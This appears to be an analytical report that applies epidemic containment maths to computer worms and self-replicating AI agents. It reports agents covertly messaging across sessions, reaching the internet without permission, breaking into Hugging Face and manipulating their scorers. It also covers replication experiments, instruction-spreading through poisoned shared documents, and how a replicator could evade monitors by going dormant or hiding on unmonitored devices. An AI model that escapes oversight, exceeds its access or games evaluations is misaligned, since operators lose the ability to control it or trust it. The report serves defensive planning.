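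For measures that apply only to detected cases, Parag also derives the smallest share of infections that authorities must find. Without delays, this share is 1 − 1/R0, which is the 2004 condition in another form. It is 60% for an R0 of 2.5, 80% for 5 and 83% for Delta's R0 of 6. If authorities find a smaller share, they need general limits on contact even if they perfectly isolate everyone they find.

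Delays between infection and symptoms make containment harder. In a simulation with an R0 of 2 and generation times like those of COVID-19, measures that would have reduced R to 0.5 if symptoms began at infection could not control the outbreak when symptoms began an average of four or more days later.

That four-day limit should not be taken literally, because it depends on how the model represents the harm from delay. In Parag's equations, finding a case late prevents as many infections as finding it early, but on later dates. In reality, nobody can prevent infections that have already happened, which is why Fraser and colleagues counted them in θ.

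Parlangeli notes in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops* that the method has other limitations. It applies only early in an epidemic, before many people are immune, and it leaves out chance. It also assumes that measures operate continuously, as quarantine does, so it doesn't cover a lockdown that begins suddenly. The mathematician Alfio Quarteroni told Parlangeli that the work was a core contribution to the field, but that he would like to see it tested on a real epidemic.

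## How long computer worms and AI agents went unnoticed, 2001 to 2026

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without human help. Worms differ as much as diseases do in how soon people notice them. Code Red was obvious within hours in 2001, while Stuxnet spread for about a year before anyone identified it.

More recently, researchers have tested whether AI systems can spread in a similar way, and in laboratories some systems have started further working copies of themselves without human help. An AI system that can do this is called an AI replicator. The only evidence from outside planned experiments is about detection, and it comes from two incidents in 2026 in which AI systems left messages for each other for weeks or months before anyone stopped them.

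### Worms that spread faster than people could react

The Code Red worm began spreading on 19 July 2001. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread faster, infecting more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

Code Red was easy to notice because it chose its targets at random. Only about one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer, so even early in the outbreak an infected computer had to contact roughly 12,000 addresses for each new infection. Anyone monitoring a network could see this traffic, which was the equivalent of obvious symptoms from the start of an infection.

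People still couldn't react in time. Moore and colleagues calculated how fast a defence would have to be, using a standard epidemic model in which the infected share of vulnerable computers, i, changes at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the number of vulnerable computers that each infected one reaches per hour. In this model of Code Red, each infected computer tried ten addresses a second, which makes β about three. At first, each infected computer therefore infected another roughly every 20 minutes.

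The researchers simulated two defences, assuming that every computer on the internet took part. With blacklisting, all other computers ignore a computer once someone has identified it as infected. With filtering, computers ignore any message that contains the worm's code, whichever computer sent it.

Blacklisting kept Code Red to 1% of vulnerable computers only if defenders blocked each infected computer within 20 minutes. The 2004 rule for isolating patients gives the same limit. A computer that stays connected for 20 minutes infects one other on average, so R is one, and any longer delay lets the worm keep spreading. Filtering allowed two hours because defenders could block every copy after detecting the worm once, whereas blacklisting required them to find each infected computer.

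To keep infections below 10%, filtering had to start within about 18 minutes for a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, and within two minutes for one a hundred times as fast. Chance also affects how far a worm spreads, as it does in small outbreaks of disease. After four hours without any defence, the simulated Code Red had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average, but more than 80% in the fastest-spreading 5% of simulations.

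These limits are optimistic because no defence covers the whole internet. If the 100 best-connected internet providers all filtered their traffic, they would cover 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm ten times as fast as Code Red would still infect at least 18% of vulnerable computers through the remaining routes, however quickly the providers reacted.

The real response to Code Red was far slower than any of these limits. It took 16 days for most owners of vulnerable computers to fix the flaw the worm used, and thousands still hadn't after six weeks. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences would have to work automatically, within minutes.

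### Stuxnet's quiet year

Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. The version that spread widely was circulating by June 2009, and a security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, less than a third of the number Code Red infected in a day.

Stuxnet went unnoticed for so long partly because its destructive part ran only where it found particular industrial equipment. Nearly all infections were therefore asymptomatic, and the owners of those computers had no reason to look for a worm.

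But later infections were easier to find. Once security companies had a sample of the worm, they could program their scanners to recognise it, even on computers that seemed to be working normally. Doctors could likewise find COVID-19 in people without symptoms once they had a test, but a scanner can check millions of computers a day at almost no cost.

### Tests of AI systems that copy themselves

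A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. To replicate, an AI system has to copy its weights and the software that runs them to another computer powerful enough to run the model, then start the copy. If it doesn't have permission to use that computer, it also has to break in.

Early tests of AI self-replication did not require models to break into other computers. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, on computers they could already use. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into separate skills such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least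 once in ten attempts. The benchmark did not test whether a model could combine these skills in one complete attempt.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, published the first complete demonstration in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, to break into a server and set up a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

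| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |

The last two columns differ because agents often refused the task. Air and colleagues report mainly the higher figures, which better describe what someone could do with a model that doesn't refuse. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This shows that they could break in and install a model, but not that they could replicate themselves.

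Success rates rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Companies have released stronger models since, so current models can probably do more than the table shows.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made three successive copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, before the researchers ended the experiment. Each copy launched the next attempt without human help.

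That chain shows what is possible, but most attempts failed in separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B. Excluding refusals, agents succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, only about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy if each agent had a single attempt. The targets also differed, so the decline doesn't show that later copies were less capable. A replicator outside a laboratory could try many targets.

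The targets were easy because each had one simple security flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agents which server to attack, though not what the flaw was. Every target also had the powerful processors needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with such processors would be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI systems spreading on their own. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

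### An AI worm on a network of 33 computers

The agents in the Palisade experiments attacked one target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, instead released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting with one agent and letting the worm spread for seven days.

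On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 computers and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs. Guan and colleagues don't report an average time per copy, but 5.1 generations in seven days means an average of at most about 33 hours per generation along the longest chain.

The AI worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas the simulated Code Red reached half of a much larger population in less than four hours. The AI worm was slower because it had to study each computer and plan an attack, which took hundreds of requests to the language model, whereas Code Red tried the same attack everywhere. Guan and colleagues expect this process to become faster as models and processors improve.

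Across all 15 runs, the worm made 954 attacks and produced 306 copies, a success rate of 32%. It still spread widely because different copies kept attacking computers that earlier attacks had failed to infect. The success rate of a single attack is therefore a poor guide to R, which depends on how many attacks each copy can make before someone stops it.

Most of the 20.4 copies contained only the agent's software and sent their requests to a language model running elsewhere. Only five of the 33 computers represented machines with processors suitable for the model, and even for those five, the main experiments used a shared group of processors to save equipment. In a separate test, the worm installed and started both the model and the agent in 69% of 32 attempts.

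The network was also unusually vulnerable because every computer had at least one security flaw, could connect to every other, and had no active defences. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could have recognised.

Neither the Toronto nor the Palisade experiments measured how long copies would go unnoticed, because nobody was trying to find them. Air and colleagues compare their copying time of 30 to 60 minutes with a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that estimate is for ordinary intrusions, and an AI system might be easier to notice. In the Palisade experiments, copying the larger Qwen model meant transferring about 119 gigabytes and then keeping expensive processors busy.

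Recognising one copy might also help less than it did against Code Red. The Toronto worm used different flaws on different computers, so no single repair would have stopped it. Moore and colleagues had pointed out that if a worm looked different on every computer, filtering would work no better than blacklisting, and defenders would have to find the copies one by one.

### Uneven spread among simulated assistants

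AI systems can also spread instructions to each other without copying any software. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a September 2026 paper, describes simulations in which people used AI assistants to read and write shared documents. An attacker hid an instruction in a document. If an assistant stored the instruction in its memory and later put it into another document, the next assistant to read that document could store it too. An assistant is "infected" here if it has stored the instruction.

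The largest simulations had 30 assistants and lasted up to 60 time steps. The instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and 90–100% of those running the two least resistant. The longest chain had eight infections. Assistants infected early passed the instruction to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, fell below one as fewer uninfected assistants remained.

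Spread was uneven, as it was for SARS and COVID-19. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of infections. Some were infected too late to pass the instruction on, but even among those infected in the first half of the simulations, 43% infected no others. Each of the three assistants that infected the most others had the most readers for its documents in its simulation.

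The generation time also varied. In the longest chain, seven successive transmissions took 39 time steps, about 5.6 each, and individual transmissions took between two and eight steps. When a document infected a reader, it typically did so three steps after an assistant wrote it. These steps don't correspond to any fixed number of hours, so they can't show how fast an instruction would spread among real assistants.

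A few documents remained infectious for much longer. One infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its simulation. In another simulation, one line of infections paused for 23 steps and then resumed, because infected documents were still in circulation. A quiet period would be weaker evidence that the outbreak had ended than it was for SARS, since somebody might open an old infected document at any time.

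The simulations may overstate how easily such an instruction would spread. The attacker had an outside service that restored the instruction's wording, which otherwise degraded as assistants passed it on. The researchers also adapted the instruction to each model, which took 109 trial runs for the easiest model and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. They expect a longer search would have succeeded but didn't test this.

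### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents passed messages between separate sessions without anyone intending them to. None of these agents is known to have copied its weights, so the incidents are evidence of how long unexpected activity by agents can go undetected, but not of how an AI replicator would spread.

The better documented incident began inside OpenAI, which published a technical report on it in August 2026. Agents in the company's training and testing sessions used an internal storage service to leave messages that agents in other sessions could read. In July, agents trying to solve security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers.

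| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to the storage service |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the storage service to reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
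| 4–5 July | Agents' activity makes the service fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert, and staff begin stopping the tests |
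| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the first alarm. An internal team noticed the activity about two weeks after the first message, but OpenAI began stopping the tests 68 days after that message. The warnings in between resemble the January 2003 warning that reached every hospital in Guangdong but changed little, though the information spread less widely at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board.

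That incident could have ended the activity. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the storage service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board. They hadn't understood how agents were using the service, so they didn't check whether the messages would return. Agents had a new board running less than three days after the rebuilt service came online.

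Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. Their significance is clearer in hindsight, especially since staff expected agents in security tests to behave like attackers, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere could look like a normal part of the test.

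Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the incident five days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI's decisive alert came three days later. OpenAI then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation.

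Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found most of the remaining activity quickly. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Early on 20 July, they shut down six groups of agent-started programs, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The search was easier because most of the activity was on OpenAI's own systems.

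By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family. In a separate test on 19 July, agents from a different model also found some of the material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### Messages on a German wiki

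In the other incident, agents began writing in May 2026 to a German wiki, a website that visitors can edit. Outsiders discovered the messages in late August, at least twelve weeks later. They then searched for the same text and found more sites where agents had written.

The messages had gone unnoticed on a website for months, but others were easy to find because they used the same wording. Security companies could likewise search for more copies of Stuxnet once they had one. A text search misses messages with different wording and pages that search engines don't cover, so agents may have used more sites than people found.

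The known delays may also be shorter than is typical, because they come only from activity that somebody eventually found. A list of worms made in July 2009 would have omitted Stuxnet because it had not yet been discovered. The record for 2026 likewise omits any similar activity by AI agents that is still undiscovered.

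## Applying the rule to AI systems that copy themselves

The 2004 rule does not depend on biology, so it also works for programs. Applying it to AI systems that copy themselves requires deciding what counts as a case, an infection or a symptom, and then estimating numbers that nobody has measured.

No AI replicator is known to have spread outside an experiment, and *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still describes full escape as hypothetical.

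### Cases, infections and symptoms

Researchers have borrowed some of these terms for AI agents that pass unsafe plans to each other through messages and shared files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a case as a session in which an agent follows such a plan. A session is "exposed" if it has received the plan but not acted on it, and "recovered" once the agent drops the plan or someone quarantines or resets the session. The agents send each other only text, not model weights.

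An AI replicator copies the whole system, so some terms need a different meaning. Table entries marked "proposed here" are direct analogies with disease rather than published definitions.

| Term | Meaning for an AI replicator | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One running copy that can make further copies | Proposed here |
| New infection | The start of a working copy that can repeat the process elsewhere | Air and colleagues |
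| R | The average number of new copies each copy starts | Adapted from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which counts infected assistants |
| Symptom | Anything that could alert someone to a copy, such as unusual traffic, a high computing bill or damage | Proposed here |
| θ | The share of copying that happens before anyone finds the copy responsible | Proposed here |
| Isolation | Disconnecting or resetting a computer known to run a copy | Adapted from Wu and colleagues, who apply it to sessions |
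| Quarantine | Disconnecting computers that a copy has contacted, before anyone knows whether they run one | Proposed here |
| Contact tracing | Using logs to find the computers a copy contacted and the one it came from | Proposed here |

The analogy fails for immunity. Most people who recover from an infection are protected for a while, but in the model by Wu and colleagues, an agent can pick up the same plan again after a reset. A cleaned computer also remains vulnerable until someone fixes the flaw that let the replicator in.

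Wu and colleagues also distinguish how often misbehaviour starts from how easily it spreads. They gave AI agents 20 simulated workplace tasks. Agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks they inherited half-finished from another model that had already prepared that action. An AI system that rarely misbehaves on its own may therefore still spread misbehaviour easily.

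Even a very low rate of spontaneous misbehaviour eventually produces a first case. If the chance is p each time and there are M independent opportunities, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is one in a million and M is one million, that is 63%. Lowering p reduces the number of outbreaks that start, as border controls do for a disease, but it doesn't change R once an outbreak has started.

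### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that each copy of a replicator makes another every ten days on average, and runs for an average of 30 days if nobody intervenes. Each copy then makes three others on average, so R0 is 3. For simplicity, a running copy's chance of making another and its chance of stopping each stay the same from day to day.

The number of copies grows by a tenth a day through copying and shrinks by a thirtieth a day as copies stop, so the net growth rate is one fifteenth a day. After 90 unnoticed days, one copy has become, on average, e^(90/15), or about 400. About one time in three, the first copy and all its descendants stop by chance.

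Even with R0 fixed at 3, the number of copies running after 90 days depends heavily on when they copy themselves. There would be about 270 if every copy made three others, on exactly days 10, 20 and 30, and about 5,400 if every copy ran for exactly 30 days and copied itself at random moments.

Now someone raises the alarm, and responders take an average of five days to find each copy. In that time a copy makes an average of 0.5 others, so R is 0.5. The population shrinks by about a tenth each day and falls below one after 60 days. By then responders have found about 800 copies, half of them made after the alarm.

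If the alarm came 30 days later, there would be about 3,000 copies and the cleanup would take 80 days, but the same response would still work.

Copies that responders cannot find are more dangerous. Suppose that a share h of copies run on computers nobody monitors, so they last their full 30 days and make three others each. Then

R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 3h

which reaches one when h is 20%. Searching faster raises this limit, but not by much:

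| Average time to find a copy on a monitored computer | R if every computer is monitored | Highest share of unfindable copies before R exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 31% |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 20% |
| 8 days | 0.8 | 9% |
| 10 days | 1.0 | 0% |

If more than a third of copies were unfindable, R would exceed one even if responders found the rest instantly. The 2004 limit of 1/R0 applies here too, because only the unfindable copies would spread.

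A smaller unfindable share still makes the cleanup much longer. If the share is 10%, R is 0.75, but clearing the 400 copies takes almost a year instead of 60 days. Responders quickly remove most of the copies they can find, so unfindable ones soon make up about half of those still running.

Copies on unwatched machines matter more than the late alarm. Even if the alarm came after 30 days, when there would be only about seven copies, the population would keep growing slowly if a quarter of copies were unfindable, because R would be 1.125.

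The 20% limit assumes that every copy is equally likely to land on an unmonitored computer. In practice, a copy on a home device might mostly reach other home devices. If more than a third of the copies made on unmonitored computers land on other unmonitored computers, the outbreak can continue even if responders instantly clear every monitored computer. Wu and colleagues allow for such differences with a matrix showing how many new cases each type of agent causes among agents of every type, and they use the matrix's largest eigenvalue in place of R0.

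The time to detection also matters when agents spread instructions instead of copying themselves. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each agent has five contacts per message cycle. It multiplies those contacts by the chance of passing on an attack and gets an R0 of 2.0 for the most resistant model. But this product counts only the infections in one cycle. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infected agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and could infect 40 others. The paper also considers operators who clean up half of all infected agents every cycle, in which case each infected agent could still infect four others.

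### What makes software easier to contain than a virus

If copies are identical, one sample is enough to recognise the rest, as it was with Stuxnet. In the worked example, a scan that removed 90% of the 400 copies would leave 40, which would grow back to 400 in about five weeks if nobody scanned again.

Exact matching is also easy to evade. Changing one number in a model's weights gives the file a different digital fingerprint while hardly affecting how the model works, so scanners would have to recognise close matches too.

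Logs could make contact tracing more reliable for AI systems than for diseases, because tracers would not depend on anyone's memory. Fraser and colleagues' simplified formula for perfect tracing, R0 × θ / (2 − θ), is useful here because its assumption about infectiousness fits the worked example.

If responders find copies after five days on average, θ is one sixth, and perfect tracing lowers R from 0.5 to about 0.27. If they take 12 days, tracing lowers R from 1.2 to 0.75, so the number of copies shrinks instead of growing. The calculation assumes that responders who find one copy immediately find every copy it made, and that they can still trace copies whose source has already stopped running. Tracing can also reveal copies on unmonitored computers if the copy that made them ran on a computer with logs.

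A single company can sometimes stop many copies at once, which no health authority can do with a virus. If a replicator rents computers from one cloud provider, the provider can shut them all down. If it consists only of agent software that sends requests to a company's model, the company can block those requests.

When agents need permission to start other agents, companies can also limit copying in advance by refusing some requests. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models this as a branching process. If each agent asks to start b others, the population dies out as long as fewer than one in b requests is granted, or 25% when each agent asks to start four. Above that limit, refusing some requests only slows the growth, and containment requires a cap on the total number of agent starts.

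### What makes it harder

Software can copy itself much faster than people infect each other. Palisade Research built a simulator based on the copying times and success rates in its experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this result an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of poorly defended computers. At the simulated speed, responders would have to find each copy within about 76 minutes on average to keep R below one.

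A replicator could also store copies that do not run, which would use no processing power and send no traffic. WHO could declare SARS over after two incubation periods without a new case, but no comparable waiting period exists for stored copies, because they can stay dormant indefinitely.

Cutting the network connection might not help either. Takashita found six ways one coding agent could carry something over from one session to the next, none of which used the network.

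Private hardware may become the hardest problem. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models could run on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to reach the level needed to replicate by the end of 2026 if the past rate of improvement continued.

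Such a replicator might take days to double, giving responders more time than in Palisade's simulation. But no one could shut it off from a central point, and few people monitor household devices such as ovens. In the worked example, these devices could easily push the unfindable share above 20%.

### Symptoms that a replicator can postpone

For a disease, θ depends partly on how closely people watch for symptoms. A capable AI replicator might also be able to choose when to be conspicuous, which a virus cannot do. θ could then change during an outbreak, so responders could not rely on an early measurement of it.

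Some symptoms are easier to postpone than others. A replicator doesn't have to cause damage, so it could spread indefinitely before doing any. It could reduce computing bills by running less often, but it would then work more slowly. Copying is harder to hide completely, because the weights have to be transferred to the new computer.

Defenders therefore gain most from watching for copying itself. Suppose monitoring blocks each copying attempt with probability p and also exposes the copy that made it. A copy that keeps trying until it is caught makes an average of (1 − p)/p others, so R falls below one when p is more than one half. Copying more slowly does not help the replicator, because each attempt carries the same risk. If defenders instead depend on noticing damage, a replicator that delays causing any can push θ, the share of copying that happens before detection, close to one.

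θ can rise during a cleanup even if no copy is trying to hide. If copies differ, responders will find the conspicuous ones first, and the quiet ones will make more of the next generation. Responders who see their average detection time improve in the first weeks should not assume that it will stay that way.

Some evidence suggests that current agents pay attention to what might expose them. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the test answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Hiding copies of themselves is a different task, but it requires similar reasoning about what an observer can see.

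### Would anyone notice?

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks that a rogue AI will soon be impossible to stop, since it could spread copies across thousands of machines in many countries, according to Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Min reports a similar warning from researchers that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough (*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, 2026).

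Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI projects at a business school, called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached". Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate itself.

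The two sides are partly talking about different models and networks. Copying Palisade's 119-gigabyte Qwen model would fill a one-gigabit connection for at least a quarter of an hour. A company that watches its network should notice that, unless it regularly moves files of that size. But a model with nine billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, is only about 4.5 gigabytes, similar to a film. A copy could also download the weights from a public website, as many legitimate users do.

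The experts' argument is therefore strong for the largest models on well-run networks, but weak for small models on home devices. The easiest models to hide are also the least capable for now, but that protection is temporary if small models keep improving as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough assessment of what AI agents could do inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies monitored those models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

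METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering.

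In terms of the 2004 rule, METR found that the first alarm might come late but that case finding would probably work. The OpenAI incident a few months later fits this, since the alarm came late and the search that followed was quick.

METR's finding applies only to agents on the companies' own systems, where staff can read what models write while reasoning, and not to a model running unmonitored on a stranger's TV box. The agents relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a plan to escape would probably appear there before it had any other effect. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

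The assessment also had weaknesses as a check on the companies, which could redact information and could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months, and companies have since released considerably stronger models.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, calls relying only on containment or alignment "a kind of wishful thinking" in a statement quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. He says a few rogue AIs may already exist, though they are probably not very capable or long-lived without human support. He expects many more within a few years and thinks people should work out how to detect and manage them.

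Achiam's picture of the present resembles a disease that has an R below one but keeps arriving from elsewhere. In the worked example, if one new replicator escaped every day and responders took five days to find each copy, R would be 0.5 and about ten copies would be running at any time. If responders took nine days, R would be 0.9 and about 90 would be running. So finding copies quickly is still important even for someone who has given up on eliminating them.

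Achiam expects the outcome to be far less catastrophic than many people predict, because he doubts that rogue AIs will have much coercive power. According to the website, however, they could gain such power by taking over the software that runs banks, electricity grids or air traffic control. The rule cannot settle this dispute, because R does not measure how much harm each copy does. But if a single copy could cause a disaster, holding the number of copies steady would not be enough.

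### What responders can do in advance

The most important preparation is to search for copies before anything harmful happens. Regular scans could lower θ for computers, as regular testing did for COVID-19. If the only check in the worked example is a monthly computing bill that always reveals a copy, copies run for an average of 11 days and R is about 1.1. With a weekly check, R is about 0.3.

Warning systems can also count signs that come before harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale on which isolated incidents in real use are level 2, a consistent pattern across several incidents is level 3, and measurable harm appears only at level 4 of 5. Verma (2026), at the same institute, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

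Defenders should also measure how long each copy runs before they find it, though records of real incidents leave out the copies that nobody found. Suppose defenders find 80 of 100 copies after an average of five days and never find the other 20. Their records would suggest an R of 0.5, but the true R would be 1.0. Planting harmless test programs on a network avoids this problem, since the testers know how many they planted.

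Responders can trace where a copy came from only if the logs go back to when it was made. In the worked example, about 95% of the copies running on day 90 are less than 30 days old, so 30 days of logs would show where nearly all of them came from. Those logs would not show how the outbreak began, which responders need to know to stop the next one.

Someone also has to be able to read the records in time. Axios reports that Cotra and two colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they couldn't confirm this. Their investigation focused on one week in July, although OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble in May.

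Finally, the people who might have to act should agree beforehand on who does what. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

A single company could set a rule for which alert stops which tests and who may overrule it. No single organisation has the authority to do this for copies on private devices. Internet providers can block traffic and manufacturers can send out updates, but many owners, living under different laws, may have to disconnect their devices themselves. Working out who should do what after the alarm would add days to the time each copy runs.
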